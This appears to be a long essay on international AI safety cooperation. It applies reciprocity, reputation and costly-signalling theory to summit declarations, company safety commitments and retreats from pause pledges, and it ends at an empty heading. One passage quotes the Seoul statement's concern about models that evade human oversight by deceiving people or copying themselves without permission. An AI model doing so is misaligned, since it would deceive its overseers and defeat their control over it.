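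Most concessions on AI safety would resemble the rare earths more than the soybeans. Even computing power, which governments can count, has no obvious exchange rate. The UN panel put the American share of the leading AI supercomputers at about 75% and the Chinese share at 15%. If each country gave up a tenth of its own capacity, the United States would lose 7.5 percentage points and China 1.5, and the American lead would stay at five to one. If each gave up 5 points, the lead would grow to seven to one. The United States could object to the first deal because it would give up five times as much as China, and China could object to the second because it would fall further behind.

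Other exchanges are also hard to balance. A month's delay in releasing a model hurts a company that is about to take the lead more than one that is a year behind. Two test methods may differ enormously in value, and a good test for biological weapons knowledge may contain information that neither government wants to share. Balancing incident reports would make especially little sense, since a country with safer laboratories should have fewer to send.

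States also lack an obvious referee. The Network has the technical staff, but China is not a member, while the UN panel has a broader mandate but no power to inspect. Measurement is difficult even among friendly states, as the 6.5-point gap in the Network's first joint test showed.

Governments could avoid some of this by trading acts that are easy to verify, even if their value is hard to judge. Each could give the other ten days' notice before a company releases a model above an agreed size, or each could staff a contact point by the same date. Ten days' notice may be worth more to China than to the United States, but both would know whether they had received it. Unless the acts are simultaneous, one government still has to go first, and *Exchange and Reciprocity in International Negotiations* notes that the first mover risks exploitation and has to trust the other side.

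### Who contributes to the Network and the OECD

The Network's members have avoided this bargaining because they don't require equal exchanges. Suppose Singapore can lend a testing platform to Kenya, Kenya can supply Kiswahili speakers to the United Kingdom, and the United Kingdom can give a cybersecurity test to Singapore. Each favour takes 1 point from the giver and adds 3 to the receiver. No two of these countries can trade favours directly, so under strict specific reciprocity none of them would help. If all three contribute, trusting that they will be helped in turn, each gains 2 points overall.

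In practice, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States have led most of the work. Kenya gets access to methods that would be expensive for it to develop alone, but it also provides languages and local knowledge that the richer members lack.

The exercise reports list the tasks each institute did but don't estimate what those tasks were worth. The closest thing to a record of what the institutes owe each other is the coding by Adan and colleagues, though they did not produce it for that purpose.

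We would expect no ledger under diffuse reciprocity, but the lack of one doesn't prove that members are reciprocating. Singapore has its own reasons to want tests in Asian languages, and the United Kingdom would study hacking by AI agents anyway. If each member is only sharing the results of work it would have done alone, the Network is closer to harmony in Keohane's sense. Better evidence of reciprocity would be a member spending money on something that mainly helped another, such as the United Kingdom paying for tests in Kiswahili because it expected help elsewhere later.

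Free riding is also hard to punish because much of the output is public. Every government can read the International AI Safety Report, for example, and the United States lost no access when it withheld its support from the 2026 edition. Members could penalize a free rider only by withholding what they keep among themselves, such as shared code and staff time.

OECD members pay into the main budget under a formula based largely on the size of their economies, but the formula doesn't cover contributions to particular AI projects, such as the Hiroshima reports. Nobody penalised French organisations for filing no reports in 2025, and they filed ten in 2026. A rule that required equal numbers of reports each year might have driven France away before it had a reason to take part. It might also have kept some of the nine organisations that did not report again.

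### Whether rivals should start with exact exchanges

Keohane thought specific reciprocity was the right starting point when states share few norms of obligation but could still gain from cooperating. These conditions describe the United States and China better than the Network. Neither government is likely to contribute to AI safety expecting the other to return the favour some day.

Rivals have sometimes exchanged concessions without a treaty. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons. Eight days later, Mikhail Gorbachev promised similar steps. Both countries removed thousands of weapons from service without inspectors or an exact accounting. But the Soviet Union was falling apart, and both leaders wanted its scattered warheads somewhere safer. Americans also disputed for years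 whether Russia had done everything it promised.

Insisting on an equal return can also stall a policy that a government should want anyway. British officials spent much of the 1830s trying, with little success, to negotiate matching tariff cuts with other countries, and in the 1840s Britain cut many of its tariffs alone. Arthur Dunkel, the head of the GATT, complained in 1984 that the search for reciprocity threatened to set back trade liberalisation. Keohane replied that holding out can still be good politics if it persuades others to cut their tariffs sooner. A government would gain from securing its own AI laboratories against theft or testing models for hacking ability even if its rival did neither, so it would be foolish to hold back such measures as bargaining chips.

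Exchanges between rivals can also break down because they disagree about what counts as an equal exchange. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to negotiate "in a spirit of reciprocity". George Breslauer, whom Keohane cites, thought détente failed partly because each side tried to define the terms of competition to its own advantage.

Even people who try to return like for like tend to overdo it. In an experiment published in 2003, Sukhwinder Shergill and colleagues had pairs of volunteers take turns pressing on each other's fingers, and told each to match the force they had just felt. The force rose by an average of 38% per turn, because people feel a push from someone else more strongly than one they make themselves. Axelrod suggested returning only nine-tenths of a tit for a tat so that feuds would fade. If governments exaggerated injuries as much as the volunteers did,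 retaliation at nine-tenths would still grow by 24% a turn (0.9 × 1.38 ≈ 1.24), and they would have to aim to return less than 72% of each injury for the feud to shrink. But governments have more time to think than the volunteers did, and China's replies in 2026 show that they can hold back.

The case is stronger for specific exchanges that are small and kept separate from the trade dispute. If one side makes a safety concession in return for a change in chip controls, every quarrel over chips or minerals also puts the safety agreement at risk. If each side instead agreed to give the other ten days' notice, each would have less to withhold. If this worked, the two governments could offer the same terms to any country with a large AI developer, much as GATT members extended the results of their bilateral bargains to all other members.

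## Reputation for keeping commitments

Under strict reciprocity, a government that breaks a promise has to fear retaliation only from the partner it cheated. Cheating does a government more harm if other governments hear of it and become wary of dealing with the one that cheated. Keohane thought regimes strengthen this effect in two ways. Their rules define what counts as a breach, so outsiders can tell a broken promise from a difference of opinion. They also bring many issues before the same members, so a government that cheats on one issue will soon need those members' cooperation on another.

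Suppose a government would gain 10 points by breaking an AI agreement, and it has five other agreements worth 4 points each. If it would lose all five by cheating, it would lose 20 points, so it keeps its promise. If cheating would reduce their value by only 30%, it would lose 6 points, so it cheats. It would break even if they lost 50% of their value. A government with only two other agreements has 8 points at stake, so even the threat of losing both would not deter it.

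Partners should react to a breach according to what they can learn from it. Suppose a partner is 80% sure that the government is reliable, and thinks that reliable governments break one promise in ten while unreliable ones break half. A single breach lowers the partner's confidence to 44%, and a kept promise raises it to 88%. But some promises are so easy that reliable governments always keep them and unreliable ones keep them 95% of the time. Keeping one of those raises confidence from 80% to only 81%. Keeping ten easy promises in a row would raise confidence slightly less than keeping one of the harder ones.

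### How far a reputation travels

Scholars disagree about how many of a state's other dealings a breach puts at risk. Keohane expected the effects to be broad, as did the legal scholar Andrew Guzman in *How International Law Works* (2008). In Rachel Brewster's summary of Guzman's account, only states with good reputations get the benefits of cooperation, and a state that makes a legal commitment offers its reputation as collateral.

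Some of the best evidence that reputation matters comes from sovereign debt. Michael Tomz, in *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), studied three centuries of lending to governments. Investors charged new borrowers more than borrowers with a record of repayment, and defaulters generally had to settle with their creditors before they could borrow again. Tomz found little sign that gunboats or trade sanctions made governments repay. A default during a depression hurt a government's standing with investors less than one in good times, and a government that kept paying while others defaulted improved its standing.

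Debt is a favourable case for reputation, though, because a missed payment is easy to see and each new loan is much like the last. Tomz's evidence shows that defaulting makes it harder for a state to borrow, but not that it makes other governments doubt its arms control commitments.

Downs and Jones argued in 2002 that all but the newest states have several reputations. An investor can be confident that the United States will repay its bonds and still doubt that it will stay in a climate agreement. If only one of the five agreements in the example resembles the AI agreement, a breach puts at most 4 points at risk, so the government cheats.

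The leader who decides to cheat may also not suffer the resulting loss of reputation. Brewster (2009), in *Unpacking the State's Reputation*, examined how governments weigh a loss that falls on "the state". Suppose a leader expects to leave office before three-quarters of the 20-point loss arrives. If the leader cares only about the remaining 5 points, he or she will cheat to gain 10. Other governments may also blame the leader instead of the country, and then the next leader starts with a fairly clean record. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus, in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, argue that leaders have international reputations of their own, formed partly by their choices at home. When an American president revoked the previous president's AI order, foreign officials may have learned more about the two presidents than about the United States.

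Brewster also objects that scholars often use reputation to explain whatever happened. If a state complies, they credit its concern for its reputation, and if it cheats, they conclude that the gain from cheating must have outweighed the harm to its reputation. Testing the theory requires measuring that harm separately.

Jonathan Mercer was even more sceptical. In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), he studied crises before the First World War and concluded that officials attribute another state's behaviour to its character when they dislike what it did, and to its circumstances when they like it. If American officials think this way, they would attribute a broken Chinese promise to China's character but a kept one to pressure or convenience, so China could lose their trust but hardly gain any. However, Mercer was studying reputations for resolve, and a reputation for honesty may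 work differently.

Newer research on security has moved away from this scepticism. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, a review of several books, describes an important step toward consensus that reputation matters, at least under certain conditions. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* adds that a state that breaks a security commitment not only looks like a poor treaty partner but also signals a threatening lack of restraint. But *Strategies of Contestation*, which reports a survey experiment on torture, trade and chemical weapons, found that governments accused of a breach can limit the damage by contesting the charge.

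None of these scholars was writing about AI. States have made few promises about AI that are specific enough to break. Companies have made many more, so most of the evidence on AI commitments is about companies.

### The White House pledges

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and assessed the companies using what they had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

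The average company scored 53%. OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, and Apple the lowest, 13%. Scores also varied widely from one promise to another:

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Report what a model can do | 100% |
| Mark or trace AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect unreleased model weights from theft | 17% |
| Share risk information with governments | 12.5% |

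The 92% average is inflated because companies that make no audio or images automatically got full marks. The eight that do make them averaged 84%. For the security of model weights, the paper gives an average of 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure fits its other results. Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero and none scored above 66.7%, so the average can't be higher than 20.8%.

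The researchers gave a zero when they found no public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, so a company with a zero may still have kept it. Companies have good reason not to describe in detail how they guard their models, and most of the commitments did not require them to publish anything. The lack of public evidence is still a problem for reputation, because customers and governments can't reward a company for precautions they don't know about.

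### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, were easier to check. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025, setting out how it would test its most advanced models for severe risks and what it would do about them. Sixteen companies signed in Seoul. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined days before the Paris summit.

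The evaluator METR, which had proposed such policies in 2023, compared three of them in August 2024 and counted twelve by March 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced more than half of them in 2025, so at least seven appeared in the weeks around the deadline. Companies also faced other pressures, since the EU was drafting its code of practice at the time, but the timing is good evidence that the summit caused at least some of them to publish, or to publish sooner.

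Progress then stopped, and the total was still twelve in December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), presented the following June, reported that eight of twenty signatories had not kept the promise. The eight include all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) and France's Mistral. Mistral has since signed the EU's code, which requires companies to give regulators a framework, so it may have one that the public can't see.

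Besides publishing a framework, the companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below them. METR recorded which published policies contained thresholds, conditions for halting deployment and conditions for halting development. Only six had all three: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42.

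*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve policies in more detail, using 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more reviewed all the scores. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best answer to each criterion from any of the twelve policies would have scored 54%, so most companies could do much better by adopting what others had already written.

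The low scores are partly due to the demanding benchmark, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational. They also scored the companies' documents rather than their conduct. The researchers work for SaferAI, a non-profit that helped G42 write its framework, and G42 came third.

The companies' vague wording matters more for their reputation than the scores do. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" an important step such as pausing development, and frequently did not say who would decide. Outsiders can't accuse a company of breaking a promise to consider something. The Seoul commitments clearly defined what counts as failing to publish, but left each company to define most other breaches for itself.

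### Retreats from the promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its policy commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues report that it cited collective action problems. Companies here face the same prisoner's dilemma as states.

That July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) criticised the change. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, and a panel of seven experts graded them in six areas. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The index also reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or voided their own pledges to pause. So four of the six companies whose policies had contained all three elements have since retreated on pausing, the promise that would burden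 them most.

Even so, Anthropic came first overall, with 2.66 out of 4.3, and had the best grade for its safety framework. OpenAI followed with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Mistral came last with 0.33. The ranking reflects many things besides whether companies keep their promises. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. Another is whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, so a company can lose credit for disagreeing with the reviewers about policy.

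A pledge to pause only if competitors do the same is weaker than an unconditional one, but a company may be more likely to keep it. Its value depends on whether competitors make the same pledge and whether each can see what the others are doing. The reviewers worry that without these conditions, every company will lower its standards to match the least careful one.

### Whether anyone paid for a lapse

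xAI is probably responsible for the clearest lapse by a single company. According to Stelling and colleagues, its framework promised to share evaluation results, but the company released the Grok 4 model without a model card, the document that usually contains them. A draft of the framework also included specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks, and the final version left the thresholds out.

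In the 2026 index, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade. But the reviewers also criticised xAI's weak governance and cited reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors, so the missing model card can explain at most part of the fall. None of these studies identifies a customer, investor or government contract that a company lost because it broke a safety pledge.

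The index describes how Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. One case proves little, but it is the reverse of what the theory requires, which is that actors lose more by breaking promises than by keeping them.

Governments have not imposed much of a penalty either. At Bletchley Park in 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By April 2024, three of four developers had reportedly not given that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Governments announced the next set of commitments a month later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which officially lists the Seoul signatories, was last changed on 7 February 2025 to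 add companies, but it doesn't show which signatories missed the deadline. Non-profits such as METR keep that record instead, although Keohane expected this to be one of the main services a regime would provide.

Under California's SB 53, a large developer that violates its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Brewster (2013) warns that a formal penalty can make a treaty easier to break, because a state that accepts the penalty can claim to have met its obligations, and its reputation suffers less. The same could happen with companies. If skipping a promised test let a company launch a week earlier and earn an extra $20 million, a $1 million fine would be a small expense. But an official finding that a company broke its word could hurt it more than a complaint from a non-profit, especially with customers who have never heard of the non-profit.

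A company's reputation also matters to different people than a state's does. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. A state needs treaty partners, but it doesn't have to compete with rival states to recruit engineers. It also can't escape its record by closing down or merging with a competitor.

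A company's lapse is also weak evidence about whether its home state keeps commitments. Other governments have no obvious reason to trust France less on trade because Mistral didn't publish a document. They would have a reason if France had promised that its companies would comply, as governments would have to do in any agreement to slow AI development.

It is hard to find a state whose reputation has suffered over AI. The governments that wanted proposals on severe risk thresholds ready for Paris dropped the matter, and none appears to have suffered for it. The closest thing to a breach is the dispute between the United States and China over chips and minerals, in which each accused the other of breaking an understanding. Their responses were reciprocity between two rivals. Reputational damage would mean that a third country, such as Brazil or Indonesia, refused an AI agreement with the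 United States because of how it had treated China.

### What a good record proves

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that even a perfect record of compliance might show little about cooperation. Many treaties have high compliance, they wrote, because they require little of states beyond what they would have done anyway. They defined a treaty's depth as how much change it demands from states, and argued that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement because they give members more reason to cheat.

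The White House results fit this argument fairly well. Every company reported what its models can do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since a company has to describe a model to sell it. Scores were much lower for protecting model weights, which is expensive, and for inviting outsiders to find flaws, which can be embarrassing. The pledges to pause were deeper still, and several companies gave them up.

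A second problem is that the governments that sign may be the ones already willing to comply. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain payments were less likely to restrict them. Jana von Stein replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that these governments differed from the others before they signed. Once she adjusted for that, most of the rule's apparent effect disappeared. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared signatories with similar non-signatories and still found an effect, but the two sides used different methods and never fully settled the matter.

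The White House pledges suggest how large this problem could be for AI. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups signed the same eight commitments, so signing can't explain the 24-point gap. Wang and colleagues suspect the first group's business already suited the commitments better. A study that compared signatories with companies that never signed could find a gap this large even if signing had changed nothing.

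Selection explains the Seoul record less well. If signing had separated willing companies from unwilling ones, nearly all the signatories should have published a framework, but eight still had not two years later. Whether signing was demanding enough to deter unwilling companies is a separate question. Selection also can't easily explain why so many frameworks appeared around the deadline, because a company that wanted to publish one anyway could have done so in any month.

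Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the safety commitments in Seoul, but the Carnegie Endowment notes that the others' absence was not necessarily due to a lack of interest. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a separate set of safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. Disclosure has been limited in China too. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by the Beijing-based firm Concordia AI in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results from their risk evaluations.

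### Misunderstanding or temptation

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes took a more charitable view of broken promises, and Downs and his co-authors were partly replying to them. In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), the Chayeses argued that states usually mean to keep their treaties. When states fail, it is often because the text is ambiguous, they lack the money or expertise, or the change takes time. The Chayeses therefore thought the best response was to clarify the rules, help struggling members and ask them to explain themselves. They argued that sanctions are hard to organise and seldom help. Scholars call this the managerial approach.

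Some of the AI record supports the Chayeses' view. The two researchers who scored the White House pledges initially disagreed on almost a quarter of the scores, and Wang and colleagues blame much of this on the wording. One pledge committed companies "generally" to "advancing privacy" and "protecting children", without saying what either would involve. Companies that mostly don't develop models also pledged to secure model weights. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise pledges that suit the companies making them, and a public report after six months on what each company did. The Chayeses would probably have recommended much the same.

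Lack of capacity may explain some of the missing Seoul frameworks. Inflection AI, another signatory without one, had lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before the summit. But lack of capacity can't explain all of them, since Cohere and Magic are also small companies and both published frameworks.

The managerial approach is least able to explain the retreats from promises to pause. Anthropic had written the policy itself and had the staff to carry it out, and it said it retreated because of what its competitors might do. Clearer wording or technical help would not have addressed that concern. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect such a promise to last only if companies faced a penalty for breaking it that outweighed the advantage of not pausing.

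## Cheap talk and costly signals in summit commitments

Reputations take years to form, so a government often has to judge another's promise before the other has kept or broken it. Most promises at the AI summits are cheap talk, which means that a government gives up nothing by making them and isn't bound by them. Game theorists have worked out when a listener can still learn something from such statements and when the speaker has to give something up to be believed.

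### When costless statements inform

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that a speaker can credibly convey more information when its interests are closer to the listener's.

Suppose a government has privately tested an AI model and knows how dangerous it is on a scale from 0 to 1. Other governments consider every value equally likely. They want to match their precautions to the danger, but the first government wants them to go 0.1 further. It can credibly report whether the danger is above or below 0.3, but not the exact figure, because the others know it would have a reason to add 0.1. The others will respond to "low" with precautions of 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65, the averages of the two ranges. If the true figure is 0.3, the first government wants 0.4, which is halfway between these responses. It prefers the weaker response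 when the figure is below 0.3 and the stronger one when it is above, so it has no reason to lie. If it wanted the others to go more than 0.25 further than they want to, they could learn nothing from its statements.

A vague declaration may therefore be as precise as governments can make it without losing credibility. A simpler explanation is that dozens of delegations seeking consensus will drop anything that one of them dislikes.

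In *Cheap Talk* (1996), Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin discuss two tests for a speaker's statements about its plans. A statement is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. In the earlier coordination game, "we will use format X" passes both tests. In the prisoner's dilemma, "we will hold back" fails both, because a state wants its rival to hold back regardless of its own plans, and gains by racing if the rival does. Summit declarations should therefore be better at settling definitions and test formats than at slowing a race.

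### What a signal has to cost

When talk fails to convince, a sincere state can try to do something that an insincere one would not. Suppose being believed is worth 4 points to a sincere state, which wants years of cooperation, and 2 points to an insincere one, which wants a single chance to cheat.

| Price of the signal | Sincere state's net gain | Insincere state's net gain | Who sends it |
|---|---|---|---|
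| 1 | 3 | 1 | Both |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | Only the sincere state |
| 5 | −1 | −3 | Neither |

Any price between 2 and 4 separates the two. Below 2, both would send the signal, so the listener learns nothing from it.

A signal can be credible even if a sincere state loses little by sending it, provided that an insincere state would lose more than it gains. Suppose being believed is worth 4 points to either state. Letting inspectors into its laboratories would take 1 point's worth of staff time from a sincere state. An insincere state would lose 5 points because the inspectors would find its secret project, so only the sincere state will invite them.

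Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). A government sinks costs when it pays in advance, whatever happens later, for example by building a testing laboratory. It ties its hands when it faces a penalty only if it breaks its word, for example when its leader makes a public promise that voters would punish them for breaking. If the penalty is worth 3 points, a sincere government loses nothing, while an insincere one would lose 3 to gain 2. Fearon concluded that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although in a military crisis this makes war more likely because they can't easily back down.

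Tying hands works only if someone notices the breach. If voters notice with probability *p*, the expected punishment is 3*p*, which exceeds 2 only when *p* is above two-thirds. Few voters follow AI summits that closely, and companies that missed their Seoul deadline suffered little for it.

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), Andrew Kydd studied how states that fear each other can build trust in steps. Each step has to be large enough that an aggressive state would be reluctant to take it, but small enough that a peaceful state can survive if its rival takes advantage. Kydd's main example is Mikhail Gorbachev, whose concessions in the late 1980s included a promise to cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops.

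In the earlier monitoring example, state A thought B was 75% likely to cheat and would sign an agreement only if that estimate fell below 67%. Suppose B gives A advance notice of a large training run, which a sincere state would always do and an insincere one would do half the time. A's estimate falls to 60%, so it signs. If an insincere state would give notice 90% of the time, the estimate falls only to 73%, and A would need to see four independent steps like this before signing.

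### CSET's study of AI signals

The most direct application of these ideas to AI is *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It adds two kinds of costly signal to Fearon's list.

| Type of signal | When the sender pays | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Only if it breaks its word | A public promise to test models |
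| Sunk costs | In advance | A government-funded test facility |
| Instalment costs | Over time | Continuing checks on the use of chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | In advance, but it can recover some of the money | Designing models that are easier to interpret |

Reducible costs are attractive to companies but may be weak evidence of sincerity. If a signal costs 3 points and later returns 2, its net cost is 1, which an insincere sender in the earlier example would also accept.

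In one case study, Imbrie and colleagues compared OpenAI with Anthropic. OpenAI published a long account of GPT-4's risks, but they thought the rush among competitors after ChatGPT's release overshadowed such efforts. Anthropic had held back its own chatbot, Claude, until another company released a similar product. Imbrie and colleagues considered this a credible signal because Anthropic gave up an early lead. Toner, a coauthor, was on OpenAI's board at the time, so the criticism did not come from a competitor. But the case study didn't measure whether anyone's beliefs about Anthropic changed, and Imbrie and colleagues warn that audiences can misread even costly signals.

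### What the four declarations oblige states to do

Each summit has produced a main declaration, and the largest powers have not supported them consistently.

| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul (ministers), 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| China | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| European Union | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
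| Supporters at first | 28 countries and the EU | 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union | 88 countries and organisations |

The Paris figure comes from ThePrint, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* later reported 64 signatories. Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) gave 88 for New Delhi, and the number had risen to 91 by the time of Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

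At Bletchley Park, governments agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They resolved to cooperate on understanding these risks and to support a network of safety research. But the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) qualifies what they should do with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times. The only date it gives is 2024, when they hoped to meet again. It would be hard to show that a government that did almost nothing afterwards had broken any particular sentence.

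The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) is more specific about the dangers. It lists models that could meaningfully help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. It is vaguer about the ministers' own duties. They "recognize" a role in promoting outside evaluations of frontier models and "plan" to identify thresholds for severe risk, "with the ambition" of having proposals ready before the Paris summit.

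In Paris, the signatories turned to narrowing digital divides, open AI models, market concentration, jobs and the environment, and safety was one theme among many. The EU's member states treated the statement as a non-binding instrument, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) reports that the New Delhi declaration has seven pillars, called "chakras", and that its principles are voluntary.

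Kenneth Abbott, Keohane and three co-authors proposed a way to compare such texts in *The Concept of Legalization* (2000). Obligation is how far a text legally binds states. Precision is how clearly it defines what they must do. Delegation is how much authority it gives a third party to interpret the rules, apply them or settle disputes. The Council of Europe's AI convention is more legally binding than the summit texts, but it isn't much more precise and doesn't delegate much more authority.

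| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | Low | Low | Low |
| Seoul | Low | Moderate on the risks, low on what to do about them | Low |
| Paris | Low | Low | Low |
| New Delhi | Low | Low | Low |
| Council of Europe convention | High for states that ratify it | Low to moderate | Low |

These scores are judgements, and someone else might rate the Seoul text lower. But no court could enforce any of the four declarations, however they are scored.

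### What came with money, staff or law

Governments did more around the summits than they promised in the declarations. At Bletchley Park, they commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report and reached a deal with companies on vetting models before release, according to Quartz. The safety report has outlasted two changes of summit agenda. Britain and the United States also announced AI safety institutes that week. But Britain's grew out of a taskforce that the government had given £100 million in April 2023, before the summit, so the declaration can't have caused that spending.

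The most productive text from the Seoul summit was a short annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), in which ten countries and the EU promised to cooperate on safety research. Within six months, most of them had formed the Network, whose members have since committed staff to joint tests. Like the main declarations, the annex is non-binding, but its signatories already had testing bodies or were creating them, so officials could assign the work to those bodies.

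The later summits brought in far larger sums for other purposes. At the Paris summit, funders started Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI, with $400 million. The New Delhi summit ended with about $200 billion in investment, but Fortune (2026) described it as "thinner on binding commitments". A government determined to win an AI race would also welcome new data centres, so this money doesn't show which governments want restraint. Spending on testing is somewhat better evidence, although governments also test models for their own security.

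None of the four declarations required a state to change its laws, and no state appears to have changed one in order to comply.

### What the refusals reveal

If signing had no downside, it would be strange for any government to refuse. Each refusal suggests that the government expected one, and the reasons it gave indicate what it was.

A British spokesperson said the Paris statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't do enough to address hard questions about national security. Britain signed separate Paris agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity, so it was not boycotting the summit. The United States had nearly the opposite objection and disliked the statement's direction. Vice President JD Vance warned in his Paris speech that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Deccan Herald reports that the administration has since rejected what it calls efforts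 by international bodies to assert "centralised control" of AI.

A year later, the same American administration endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which is also non-binding but emphasises respect for national sovereignty. Since neither text created an obligation, the administration probably objected to the Paris wording and what signing it would imply at home.

But a signal that is hard to send is informative only if it is harder for insincere governments to send than for sincere ones. In Paris, signing was harder for governments that disliked the wording. Britain refused to sign, although it had one of the best-funded AI testing institutes in the world, while dozens of countries with no testing programme signed. Anyone who judged seriousness about safety by signatures would have ranked Britain below all of those countries.

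China's absence from the Seoul ministerial statement is harder to explain, because Beijing gave no public reason. Chinese officials may have objected to outside evaluations of their models or to thresholds written mainly by American allies. The dispute over export controls at the Geneva talks earlier that month may also have contributed. But Brazil and Ireland, which supported the Bletchley declaration, are also missing from the Seoul list. Ireland's absence is unlikely to reflect hostility to AI safety, since the EU signed. A country's absence is therefore weak evidence of its position unless its government explains why it didn't sign.

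### The case for talk

Some observers valued the declarations more highly. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the progress at Bletchley Park "nothing less than a major diplomatic achievement" because Britain had brought China, Brazil, India and Indonesia into the same commitment as the United States and the EU. The former British prime minister Liz Truss had written beforehand that nobody reasonable expected China to abide by anything agreed there. A commentator in the South China Morning Post thought she might well be right but that Britain should invite China anyway. These views are compatible, since other governments could learn little about China's intentions from its signature, but its officials did attend, even though the hosts left them out of a public meeting on safety and security risks.

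Declarations can also coordinate expectations, as the spread of shared definitions shows, and states can agree on them quickly. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argued in 2000 that governments often have good reasons to choose soft commitments, especially when they are unsure how a problem will develop. A treaty drafted in 2023 would have taken years to negotiate and would probably have regulated models that are now obsolete.

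A third benefit is that citizens can hold a government to its own words. The Soviet Union and its allies promised to respect human rights in the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a non-binding text. Dissidents in Moscow, Prague and elsewhere formed groups to monitor whether their governments kept the promise. The Soviet authorities evidently didn't expect this when they signed, and they imprisoned many of the monitors. Daniel Thomas argued in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that the pressure from these groups helped bring down communist rule.

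Something similar has happened with AI on a much smaller scale. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without publishing enough about its safety testing. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. The parliamentarians could make this accusation because the companies had promised something fairly specific, whereas a critic would have much less to quote from the New Delhi declaration. Critics also need a free press or a parliament, so this mechanism puts more pressure on Britain or the United States than on China.

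### Anthropic's delayed training run

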